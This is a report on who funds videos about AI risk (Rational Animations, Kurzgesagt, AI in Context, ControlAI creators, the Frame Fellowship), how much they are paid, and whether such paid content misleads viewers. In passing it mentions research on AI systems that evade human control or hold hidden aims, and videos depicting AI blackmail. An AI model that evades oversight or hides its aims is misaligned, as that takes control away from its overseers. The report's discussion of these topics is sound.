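| Nov 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | $285,000 (two grants) | Animation about AI and AI risk, also rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Rational Animations | $400,000 | Not given | Abramovitch |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | $1,000,000 | As in 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
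| Feb 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | €2,740,000, later cut to €1,370,000 ($1,495,355) | As in 2021 | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures |
| Three years, dates not given | Long-Term Future Fund | Rob Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber | About $300,000 | Not given | Abramovitch |
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | Contest winners | $50,000 in prizes | Creative educational work on superintelligence | *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined* |
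| 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Its own channel, AI in Context | About $334,000 for two films, with staff time | Films about AI risks | Messinger |
| From 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 30 projects by April 2026 | Planned $100,000 a month | Digital media about AI safety | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

Open Philanthropy described its other awards to animators in broader terms. The main pages are its *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* and *Should We Studio — Video Production*. Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production (2023)* reproduces the description of a smaller, final grant.

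| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | Kurzgesagt | €2,413,800 ($2,649,936) | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future; translation of existing videos | Open Philanthropy |
| Jan 2022 | Should We Studio | $2,320,000 | Animations introducing effective altruism | Open Philanthropy |
| Mar 2022 | Kurzgesagt | €2,658,344 (about $2,978,000) | Short videos, some of them on the same topics | Open Philanthropy |
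| After Mar 2022 | Kurzgesagt | €1,600,000 (about $1,700,000) | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future | Open Philanthropy |
| Oct 2023 | Should We Studio | $245,000 | As in 2022 | Longterm Wiki |

The tables group the money by its stated purpose, which may not match the subjects of the videos it paid for. Rational Animations could spend its grants on films about rationality, and Kurzgesagt could count a film about AI as one about the long-run future. The tables also leave out ControlAI, which reports how many creators it has worked with but not what it paid them.

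### Kurzgesagt's contracts

Open Philanthropy paid Kurzgesagt under contractor agreements. A contractor owes the client an agreed product, whereas a grant usually supports work that the recipient has planned for itself. Open Philanthropy has published very little about what it could demand under these agreements. It names the topics and, for the March 2022 contract, specifies short videos for platforms such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts. It does not say whether it could choose individual subjects, read scripts or ask for changes.

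These descriptions are brief, but Open Philanthropy says it typically publishes nothing about contractor agreements. Kurzgesagt's staff reviewed the description of the December 2021 contract before publication. Open Philanthropy names an aim beyond the videos themselves only for the €1.6 million contract. That aim is to grow the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks.

Kurzgesagt also publishes its general terms for sponsors. In *Let's create together!*, the studio offers to credit a sponsor that covers a video's production costs, or to sell an end card, an advertisement after the video. It lists Open Philanthropy as a partner, along with the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Templeton Foundation. The Red Cross worked with the studio on a video about a nuclear attack on a city.

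The studio says that a 2025 grant from the Gates Foundation supports "free & independently produced videos". It doesn't say the same there about Open Philanthropy's money, perhaps only because the Gates grant was newer and more worth announcing. The omission is not an admission that Open Philanthropy had a say in the scripts.

The description of Kurzgesagt's 2024 film on superintelligence names a different sponsor, Brilliant, which sells online courses in mathematics and science. Open Philanthropy's contracts were broad enough in topic to cover such a film, but there is no public evidence that it paid for this one. Its money may have helped indirectly by keeping animators employed, as may the money of every other sponsor the studio has had.

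### What Rational Animations received

Rational Animations relied far more heavily on Open Philanthropy, which gave it $285,000 in 2021, after inviting applications for outreach projects, and $1 million in 2023. In February 2024 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of €2.74 million over two years, almost three times the previous award. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz family's foundation, now lists that grant at half the amount, €1.37 million. It notes that the figure changed in January 2025 but gives no reason. The funder may have cancelled the second year, or the studio may have found money elsewhere.

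These awards do not add up to what the studio says it received. Abramovitch began with $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy, which matches the reduced figure for 2024. He added FTX's $400,000 and about 10% for donors he might have missed, which makes roughly $3.5 million. Rational Animations then told him that it had received more grants than this and that they summed to $4,395,132. If Open Philanthropy's contribution was the amount now listed, the gap is large:

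$4,395,132 − $2,780,355 (Open Philanthropy) − $400,000 (FTX) = $1,214,777

On this reading, donors whom Abramovitch does not identify gave 28% of the total. Alternatively, the studio may have counted the 2024 grant at its original size, which would bring Open Philanthropy's awards to $4,265,355, within $130,000 of the studio's total. But adding the FTX money would then exceed the total by about $270,000, so the studio would have had to leave most of that money out. Only an itemised list could settle the question, but unnamed donors are the likelier explanation because the studio mentioned additional grants and gave its total after the 2024 grant was reduced.

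The 2024 grant is the latest documented one, and its two-year term would have ended in early 2026. Rational Animations has also worked with ControlAI, which says that some of its collaborations were paid and others were free, but doesn't say which this was. It is therefore unclear how the studio is paying its animators in late 2026.

### How 80,000 Hours pays for its own films

80,000 Hours employs the presenter and producers of AI in Context and hires crews and studios for each shoot. It chooses the films' arguments without needing a sponsor's approval, though as a nonprofit it still has to satisfy its donors.

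Messinger puts the direct costs of the AI 2027 film at about $50,000 and those of the MechaHitler film at about $64,000. The second shoot cost more because of crew and studio rates in the San Francisco Bay Area, travel, and props, some of which she thinks were unnecessary. Including about 450 hours of staff time per film, the totals are about $160,000 and $174,000. She assumed the MechaHitler film took as many staff hours as the AI 2027 film and did not ask the staff again.

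Floyd had earlier given Abramovitch a lower total of $126,000 for the AI 2027 film, with almost the same direct costs. The totals differ because Messinger and Floyd valued staff time differently. Messinger's total implies a rate of about $244 an hour for 450 hours of work, and Floyd's implies about $167 an hour if he was counting the same hours.

Both totals probably understate what the channel costs to run. Over a nine-week production, 450 hours is 50 hours a week, little more than one full-time job, but the video team had four full-time staff by mid-2026. That figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), which advertised for another at a salary of $151,000 to $196,000 in the Bay Area or $109,000 to $150,000 for remote work. The channel had a fourth film in production, and 80,000 Hours wanted the new employee to help develop a second channel and bring the films to Chinese platforms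 such as Bilibili.

### Small grants and the media accelerator

Creators who don't work for a studio or a nonprofit can apply for much smaller sums. On Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, they post a public proposal with a budget, and donors decide whether to fund it. Some donors are "regrantors", who choose projects on the platform's behalf. Abramovitch is one of them, so his figures come from someone who helps fund the field he is assessing.

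The grants can be small. One maker of short videos received $2,000 a week through Manifund. Abramovitch recorded the total as $24,000, but the creator said it was $8,000 because he had completed only four weeks. Another applicant used Manifund to request flights from the Netherlands, accommodation and food to attend a fellowship for creators in San Francisco. He had already won the grand prize in a Future of Life Institute contest with a long video about AI risk.

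The Future of Life Institute offers more regular support through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, which invites applications from people who already have a following or a promising idea for reaching a new audience. The institute especially wants creators who will make AI safety a continuing part of their work. It suggests YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news, newsletters, podcasts, and a short series on jobs for an existing education channel.

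The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million a year, somewhat less than Open Philanthropy's reduced 2024 grant to Rational Animations, but spread over dozens of projects. Actual spending may have differed.

Successful applicants must disclose the institute's support in a way that suits their platform. The institute does not mention a right to approve scripts, but it influences content by choosing which proposals to fund. In September 2026 it gave priority to proposals about the industry's "race-to-replace" people, harms and incidents involving advanced AI, and ways humans could lose control.

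Huxiu reports that the institute put $8 million into a separate advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which would fund the accelerator for more than six years at its planned rate. The campaign includes advertisements in key American states where mothers talk about their children's suicides and call for regulation of AI. The public relations firm People First recruits creators for it, looking for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to speak as ordinary people, whereas the accelerator looks for creators who can explain complex AI issues. Huxiu's article is a polemic against paid messages on all sides, including the industry's, and its account of the campaign is second-hand.

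### The Frame Fellowship

The Frame Fellowship pays for creators' time and training instead of for particular videos. It grew out of a proposal by Mox, a San Francisco venue used by people in AI safety, for a paid, full-time, three-month programme for 20 people. The version that ran from January to March 2026 lasted eight weeks and took 11 of more than 150 applicants. The fellowship's founder, Singh, names Mox, Manifund and ControlAI among its partners.

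*The Frame Fellowship*, the call for applications, promised flights, housing, a stipend, meals and production resources. The Dutch creator had asked for money on Manifund to cover several of the same costs, and it is unclear why he needed to raise this money himself. In return for the support, fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. They could meet this rule with videos about office automation that never mentioned extinction, and could make the other 40% about books or climate change.

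Fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the founder's account of the first cohort. Afterwards 60% of the fellows, or six or seven people, received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The fellowship works partly as a trial period for these groups, who can see what someone makes before paying for more. The fellows thought eight weeks was too short, and reimbursements and visa paperwork took much longer than the founder had planned.

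The fellowship extended its next cohort to ten weeks (7 September to 15 November 2026) and chose 14 people, including a former CNBC correspondent and an investigative journalist who had worked for The New York Times. It also changed the terms for some of them. The founder had announced an "Amplifier" track, in which fellows would join an AI safety organisation and spread its messages.

*Meet the Fellows Frame Fellowship Cohort 2.0* names a host organisation for six of the 14 fellows. One joined MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, to attract more applicants, and another went to the Center for AI Safety. The investigative journalist joined the Midas Project, the watchdog behind Model Republic. Creators who work for a host have less independence than those who run a personal channel under the 60% rule, because part of their job is to promote the host's work.

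### ControlAI's collaborations

ControlAI went to other people's channels partly to reach more viewers, since a single paid collaboration drew about 200 times as many views as all the videos on its own channel together. The other reason was trust. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that most people rely on trusted voices to tell them which complex issues deserve attention. A familiar presenter already has an audience and some credibility, which a campaign group would need years to build.

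Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) counts 14 videos between December 2024 and January 2026, made with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers in total. Miotti and his colleagues describe the collaborations as "a mix of paid and free" and name Hank Green and Rational Animations among the partners. The group has also approached, or wants to work with, people other than AI specialists. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that AI safety advocates have contacted a TikTok creator who gives tips on using AI and the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers.

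ControlAI does not require a presenter to share its conclusions. Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype. This is some evidence of independence, but it does not show who had final control over the episode's script. ControlAI has not published its agreements with creators.

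The group supports the Frame Fellowship, but its own message is much narrower. Miotti and colleagues write that they communicate only about extinction risk from superintelligence and would consider it a failure if staff spent time promoting concern about job losses. They want an international ban on superintelligence, and they find it most useful to ask people to email or call their lawmakers.

ControlAI is seeking a budget of $50 million a year, but only a small part would go to creators. About $16 million would buy advertising, and a single team would handle creators along with journalists, academics, religious leaders and other public figures. For now ControlAI accepts only large donations and asks people considering gifts of $100,000 or more to get in touch. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby without a fixed limit and does not have to name its donors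 publicly. Viewers who learn that ControlAI funded a video may therefore be unable to find out who its donors are.

### Advertising income and dependence on donors

Makers who depend on a few donors can lose their funding for reasons unrelated to their videos. FTX's charitable fund closed within a year of opening. Open Philanthropy gave Should We Studio $2.32 million in January 2022. Its next grant to the studio, in October 2023, was a $245,000 "exit grant", a last payment to a recipient it would stop supporting. A channel that earns enough from advertising and sponsorship can keep making videos when a donor withdraws.

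Abramovitch found that most channels about AI safety were unprofitable and lived on donations, although he expects the best to support themselves eventually. The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast about AI, came close to breaking even. Over two years, it had about $500,000 in revenue and $250,000 in production costs. But Abramovitch valued the host's time at another $500,000, which left the podcast $250,000 short.

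Animated and cinematic films face a harder calculation. Advertisers pay roughly $9 for a thousand appearances of an advertisement on YouTube, by the average that Miotti and colleagues cite, and YouTube passes 55% of advertising revenue on long videos to the channel. If each of the AI 2027 film's 8.9 million views had included one advertisement, the channel's share would have been

8,900,000 × $9/1,000 × 0.55 ≈ $44,000

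This is close to the film's direct costs but little more than a quarter of its total cost. The real figure could differ considerably, because a long film can carry several advertisements and many viewers see none. Rational Animations is further from covering its costs through advertising. Its $4.4 million in grants comes to about $95,000 for each of the 46 videos it had listed by April 2025, though some of the money may have gone towards later ones. At the same advertising rate, a video would need about 19 million views to earn that much.

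Kurzgesagt can afford hand-made animation because it sells merchandise to a very large audience, which it took a decade to build. A new studio would need donors for years before it could do the same. A solo presenter with a camera has much lower costs. Drew Spartz estimated in 2025 that he had spent $100,000 and about a year of his own time on all the Species videos.

A channel funded by advertising can refuse a donor's script, but it has a financial incentive to use stronger titles when they attract more viewers. Species, where Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder", is one of the channels that Abramovitch lists as making money from their content.

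## The case for recruiting researchers and the case for moving the public

Few animated or cinematic films about AI risk can cover their costs through advertising, so most need donors. Donors and makers give two main reasons why a film can be worth the money, and a film may satisfy one but not the other. The recruitment theory is that it can lead a few capable people to work on AI safety. The public persuasion theory is that it can make enough voters care about the danger for governments to act.

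### A few people who change career

Open Philanthropy was acting on the recruitment theory when it funded Rational Animations to help grow the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks. That community could include fundraisers and civil servants as well as researchers.

The case for recruiting researchers starts from how unequally people contribute. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a viewer who emails a representative through ControlAI's online tool spends about 17 seconds. Hours don't measure results, but some of the work, such as designing a test for hidden aims in a language model, needs skills that few people have, and no number of sympathetic viewers can replace someone who has them. A donor who thinks this way can consider a video worthwhile if ten of its million viewers go on to do such work, even if the rest do nothing.

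80,000 Hours followed this reasoning when it cut its advertising. It spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTuber sponsorships, and its newsletter list doubled to more than 560,000 subscribers between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. But in a review of its work since 2023, it concluded that the advertisements were not attracting "particularly promising users" cheaply enough (80,000 Hours, 2025). It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and put more effort into its own content, starting with video.

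Hardly anyone changes career because of one video. Trazzi (2025), in *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok*, argues that one video doesn't have to be enough, because he thinks most people who ended up working in AI safety met the ideas several times, from different sources, before they acted. He calls this "progressive exposure".

His example is how he came to understand AI 2027. He first got a rough intuition from a podcast interview with two of its authors, then learned the details by reading the full scenario while listening to the audio version. Drew Spartz's video made him feel the events, and AI in Context's film made them more concrete, but he absorbed the core of the story only when he began cutting interviews with Kokotajlo into clips. He says he still lacked much of the background research. On this account, a viewer who never clicks a link may still have made some progress.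 YouTube or TikTok will recommend similar videos to anyone who seems interested, and a curious person will eventually find the courses and job listings.

In a later post, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) described a division of labour in which researchers and authors produce the ideas, podcasters question them at length, makers of technical explainers teach the details, and people like Trazzi make short clips for viewers new to the subject. He suggested that donors compare clips with clips and podcasts with podcasts, then fund whichever step is limiting the others.

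This affects who gets the credit. Suppose a student sees a clip, a film and a long interview, then takes a course and finds a research job. The course organisers can count a success, while the maker of the clip sees only one more view, even though the student might never have started without it. But the maker of any video, however thin, can say it was somebody's second exposure, and that would be hard to disprove.

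Trazzi would also give extra credit to original work. He expects that watching *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute fictional film, would change someone who has seen five videos about AI 2027 more than the average one of those five did. This is slightly at odds with his own experience, since he encountered the same scenario five times and learned something each time.

The sharpest objection came from Alice Blair, whom Trazzi had named as the kind of person his clips might reach. Blair, who had left MIT to become a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, replied that she had never used TikTok and that many of the people most likely to act on their own initiative avoid such platforms. Trazzi largely agreed, but said that most outreach, not just clips, misses people who avoid all social media, and that a friend might pass the ideas on to them over lunch. He added that his viewers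 were mostly over 24, many of them over 34, and lived in rich countries. This is evidence against the suspicion that he was reaching only teenagers, but it doesn't show how many of those viewers have Blair's initiative.

### Opinion, salience and what governments do

In Miotti's impact report, ControlAI argues that banning superintelligence would require countries to commit money, diplomatic leverage and years of attention, which they would do only if they really understood the danger. Its staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risk, so the "awareness gap" that Miotti complains of includes lawmakers as well as the public. He expects that once lawmakers understand the risk and voters are pressing them, countries will adopt national bans and then treaties modelled on those that limit nuclear weapons.

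Jeffrey Ladish came to a similar view from the research side. He left a security job at Anthropic in 2022 and started Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems can evade human control. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a couple of years later he decided there was plenty of research on this subject but not enough people to explain it. If he is right, another communicator may be more useful than another researcher. But Ladish was talking about research that demonstrates the danger, and a shortage of methods for preventing it would still be a reason to recruit researchers.

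Making people aware of a risk, or even convincing them that it is serious, may not be enough to change policy, because they may still consider other issues more important. The importance people give an issue compared with others is called its salience. Pollsters can measure it by asking people to rank the country's problems, whereas asking whether AI is developing too fast measures opinion.

Politicians care about both how many voters hold a view and how many would change their vote over it. Suppose 70% of voters want strict rules on AI and 30% oppose them, but only 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, compared with 5% of the opponents. A politician who resists the rules loses 0.7% of the electorate, while one who backs them loses 1.5%, so resisting is safer even though most voters want the rules. If the share of supporters who would switch rises to 3%, a politician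 who resists loses 2.1%, and backing the rules becomes safer even though no voter has changed their mind about them.

Real polls show a similar gap. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when an issue is a low priority for the public, elites and institutions settle the policy, and that this currently favours the technology lobby.

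American voters still had higher priorities than AI in autumn 2026. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

Three weeks after the midterms, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast. "What's missing is that it isn't yet extremely important to them." He thinks the US government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty if this were its top priority, or perhaps its second or third. His reason is that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence,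 and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines that come from a handful of factories and sit in buildings at known locations. He also thinks politicians especially fear blame for a disaster they were warned about.

Videos play a small part in this plan. Wiblin's first suggestion is to tell friends, family and colleagues about one's worries, because people take their cues from those they trust. He also lists videos to share, including a newer Kurzgesagt film about AI. A film sent by a friend has an advantage over the same film on YouTube's Home page, and it may reach someone to whom YouTube would not have recommended it.

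But greater salience might not produce the policy a donor wants. Voters who put AI at the top of their list could demand protection for their jobs, or fewer data centres near their homes, and neither would make a superintelligence safe. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, but this strong opposition doesn't clearly reflect concern about extinction.

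### Whether to start with extinction

People who want to move the public disagree about what to tell it. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children, partly because existential risk did worst in their message tests. They offer three psychological reasons: people defend themselves against reminders of death; they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like AI 2027 feels unrealistic; and they engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with a machine takeover.

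The nuclear war film *The Day After* is a difficult case for this view because it moved the American public in 1983, even though its subject was about as deadly as any. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many millions of people then alive had lived through the Second World War. Viewers of a film about superintelligence have no such memories. Trippenbach and Scala have a stake in the answer because they work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who promote this approach.

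ControlAI, by contrast, talks only about extinction. Voters need a reason to demand a ban on superintelligence, and a campaign about job losses may never give them one. *Stop Chasing Views* (2026), a guide for creators by the founder of Lens Academy, which teaches AI safety, suggests starting with a worry that viewers already have, such as deepfakes or unemployment, and leading them from there to existential risk. Its author doubts that attention to the everyday worry is enough by itself, and admits to not knowing which ways of linking the two work.

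### How the aim changes a video

A maker who takes either theory seriously will make different choices from the start.

| Choice | To recruit | To move the public |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | How a training method works and where it fails | Why the danger matters to the viewer |
| Length | Long enough to teach; clips only as a first contact | Short enough to reach people with little interest in AI |
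| Audience | People with useful skills who are free to change jobs | Voters, especially where politicians need their support |
| Call to action | Take a course or seek career advice | Contact a representative or talk to friends |
| Measure of success | People doing useful work who would not otherwise have done it | Higher salience, and then changes in policy |

Video length is the most disputed question. In an exchange that Trazzi quotes, Abramovitch asks when anyone last took action because of a video under a minute long. Michael Dickens, another participant, suspects that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. They may both be right, since a voter can learn in one minute that a danger exists, while someone deciding whether to leave a job will want many hours.

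The call to action is harder to get right than it looks. *Stop Chasing Views* breaks the result into two factors:

clicks = views × share of viewers who click

A request near the beginning of a video may lower the number of views by putting some people off, but more of those who remain will see it. AI in Context put its advice at the end of the AI 2027 film, but the average view lasted only about nine minutes. Siliconversations built a whole video around emailing representatives, and Trazzi credits it with more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views.

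The guide recommends sending nearly everyone to an introductory course, including viewers who will never work in the field. Its author argues that someone who has studied the subject for 25 hours is more likely to keep donating and writing to politicians than someone who has just watched a film. That is plausible, though Lens Academy would gain from the advice. The guide also tells creators to judge themselves by monthly clicks rather than views. Trazzi's account of repeated exposure is a reason to doubt that measure, because many of the viewers he cares about won't click on anything for years. Trazzi himself proposed counting successful calls to action, but added in the same post that this might be short-sighted.

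Success is hard to measure under either theory. ControlAI counts the lawmakers it has briefed and the messages constituents have sent, which are evidence of activity but not of how voters rank AI among other issues. Recruiters can sometimes count the jobs people get. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that the group surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of around 181 new placements attributable to it. Placements are harder to attribute to a film, which someone may watch years before being hired, than to a job board, which people use when they are looking for work.

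### An invented comparison

Suppose a donor can pay for one of two videos at the same price. A general video would reach a million people of all kinds. A technical video would reach 20,000 computer science students. All the numbers here are invented. Let 1 in 100,000 viewers of the general video take up full-time AI safety work because of it, which makes ten people, and let the rate among the students vary:

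| Students who change career | Recruits from the technical video | Recruits from the general video | Better for recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 10 | General |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 10 | Technical |

The ranking flips at a rate of 1 in 2,000. The general video has 50 times as many viewers, so the students must be 50 times as likely to change career for the technical video to match it. Most of the million general viewers couldn't do the work, which makes that ratio easier to reach. But if 2% of them are computer science students, the general video also reaches 20,000 students, and the technical video can produce more career changes only if it is more likely to persuade each student.

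Counting votes changes the comparison again, this time in favor of the general video. A commenter on Trazzi's TikTok post guessed, without much confidence, that 10,000 people who consider AI safety when they vote might be worth about as much as one full-time worker. If 5% of each video's viewers became such voters, the general video would add 50,000 voters, worth five workers, for a total of 15. The technical video would add 1,000, worth a tenth of a worker. The students' rate would then have to reach about 1 in 1,340 for the two videos to be equal, or about 1 in 340 if only 1,000 voters were worth one worker.

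So two donors can agree on every fact about the audience and still pay for different videos, because they value persuading a voter differently. That value probably also depends on how many voters are persuaded. Wiblin's argument relies on AI becoming one of a country's top few priorities, and 50,000 scattered voters may achieve nothing until many others join them. The share of viewers who change careers is nearly as hard to estimate. Among 20,000 students, the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 is ten people, who may take years to change jobs and may not remember what they watched.

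### Makers who want both

Because so much is unknown, it makes sense for some makers to pursue both aims. They can't fully choose their audience, because YouTube will show a successful film to both students and their grandparents. One aim can also serve the other. Wiblin, whose employer helps people change careers, says that full-time work is best for those who can do it, but that most people can't, and that people who speak up may cause someone else to take a full-time job in the field.

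80,000 Hours gave its video programme three aims in the 2025 review: causing career changes, raising the status of relevant ideas and motivating people to act. When AI in Context launched, Messinger and Floyd aimed at thoughtful people who followed AI lightly and hadn't decided what to make of it, but they also wanted to draw in the broader public. The AI 2027 film accordingly linked to 80,000 Hours' own site for viewers who wanted to look for a job, to the course provider BlueDot Impact for those who wanted to study, and to ControlAI for those who wanted to lobby a politician.

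In December 2025 Messinger wrote that the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned, "but we aren't sure what". A reader who worked on animal welfare asked what the team was evaluating its films for, and said that advocates in that field also lacked clear evidence that documentaries were worth their cost. The team replied that it had no final measure of success and so did not know how much impact it was having. It called this its biggest open question and hoped for an answer within a quarter or two.

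Messinger tried to compare an hour of watching with an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website. Video viewers are less likely to belong to the group's target audience and probably pay less attention, but fewer of them would have found 80,000 Hours without the film. She estimated that an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour of reading.

The 2026 follow-up dealt more with the call to action than with measurement. The March update gave no measure of the films' impact. When AI in Context announced its third film, it said it had tried harder to make the next steps clear and had built a new landing page that directs people according to whether they need context, skills or a list of opportunities. One commenter wanted the page to include things to do outside an AI safety career, such as donating or meeting people.

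## The case that paid videos mislead their audience

Recruiting and persuading viewers both depend on trust, and several critics think donors' money has made videos about AI risk less trustworthy, though they mean different things by this. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who tracks the AI safety movement, say that a few rich donors have manufactured public fear. Sabine Hossenfelder objects to what payment does to science presenters, whose audiences assume they are speaking for themselves. Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks the well-funded fight over AI safety has weakened the response to AI's effects on civil rights. One of these complaints could be true without the others. An accurate film could still crowd out other subjects, and a presenter could take money for a misleading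 video that changes nobody's mind.

### Whether donors manufactured the fear

In a November 2025 post on X, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, he cited survey results showing that 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". He relied on Weiss-Blatt for the amount of money involved. She has mapped hundreds of organisations and traces much of their funding to a small circle that includes Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. She concludes that the movement is top-down, not grassroots.

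She is right that the funding is concentrated, but it is much harder to show that the funding manufactured fear. China and the United States differ in many ways besides this spending, and the timing also weakens Sacks's argument. For a decade, most of the donors' money went into persuading elite institutions. Apart from films by a few animation studios, they had paid for little that ordinary people would see before ControlAI began working with creators in December 2024, less than a year before Sacks wrote.

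The public's main worries about AI also seem to differ from the donors'. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Seismic Foundation's research found the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. If donors had created the public's fear, one would expect their own fear to rank near the top.

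Donors also pay for messages about familiar worries, which gives critics a partial answer. The Future of Life Institute's Protect What's Human campaign, announced in February 2026, began with advertising in five states. According to Huxiu, the two main advertisements show children on bicycles, farmers and carpenters, with almost no technology. Creators who join the campaign draft and revise posts within a common framework and are paid 10 to 15 working days later, however few followers they have. A viewer who sees a carpenter worrying about AI in such a post could easily mistake it for an unprompted opinion. Even if the carpenter is sincere, "manufactured" describes the post more fairly than it describes a science programme.

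Huxiu also found a June 2026 job advertisement from the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit behind the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. The centre offered $120,000 to $160,000 a year for a social media manager who would "build the amplifier network" by recruiting creators and clip-makers to share its material.

But the biggest wave of alarm in 2026 began with a post on X, not a sponsored video. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly of OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with everyone's lives. The post passed 100 million views within days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Elon Musk called the affair a psyop. Coxon told CNN that friends had helped him with the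 wording and that he had lined up people to share the post first, but Huxiu found that nobody had produced proof of a staged operation.

### What the billions count

Weiss-Blatt's totals have grown partly because she has widened what she counts. In a post saved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she explains that two earlier summaries of the field's funding, for $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it gave roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which is where her "over $1 billion" comes from. The $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made to the institute in 2021, and it doesn't measure how much the institute spent on persuading anyone.

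Her October 2026 map totals $2.879 billion in past grants, transfers and projected commitments across the whole field, which includes technical research and policy work as well as publicity. The projected commitments haven't paid for anything yet, and including transfers can count the same dollar twice, once when a donor gives it to a foundation and again when the foundation passes it on.

Very little of this is video money. A generous count of the documented sums would include everything Rational Animations says it received ($4.4 million), smaller AI projects ($0.7 million), twenty months of the Future of Life Institute's media accelerator at its planned rate ($2 million), Open Philanthropy's awards for animation on broader subjects ($9.9 million) and the whole Protect What's Human budget ($8 million):

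$25 million / $2,879 million ≈ 0.9%

The share leaves out ControlAI's payments to creators because the group doesn't publish them. Those payments would have to total about $119 million to bring the share up to 5%, more than twice the annual budget ControlAI is still trying to raise.

Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes larger totals from a New York Post article about a Bull Moose Project report. The report puts spending by a donor network centred on Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so its donors' total spending can be far larger than their spending on AI.

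The small share doesn't fully answer Weiss-Blatt's criticism, because the same donors fund people the videos cite. A blogger's draft essay on fromjason.xyz complains that every source in one SciShow episode leads back to Anthropic, ControlAI or the Center for AI Safety. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety. A viewer who hears a company and a research nonprofit agree may assume they are independent sources.

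Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that plenty of experts outside this network are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the donors invented the worry. They are compatible with The Philadelphia Inquirer's statement that most experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger, since someone can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and expect it decades from now.

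### SciShow's "We've Lost Control of AI"

Critics have examined this episode, which Hank Green presents and ControlAI paid for, more closely than any other sponsored video about AI risk. Green warns of catastrophe and describes code as a black box that can now mimic a person's agency without anyone really knowing how. He cites the Statement on AI Risk and ends by recommending ControlAI.

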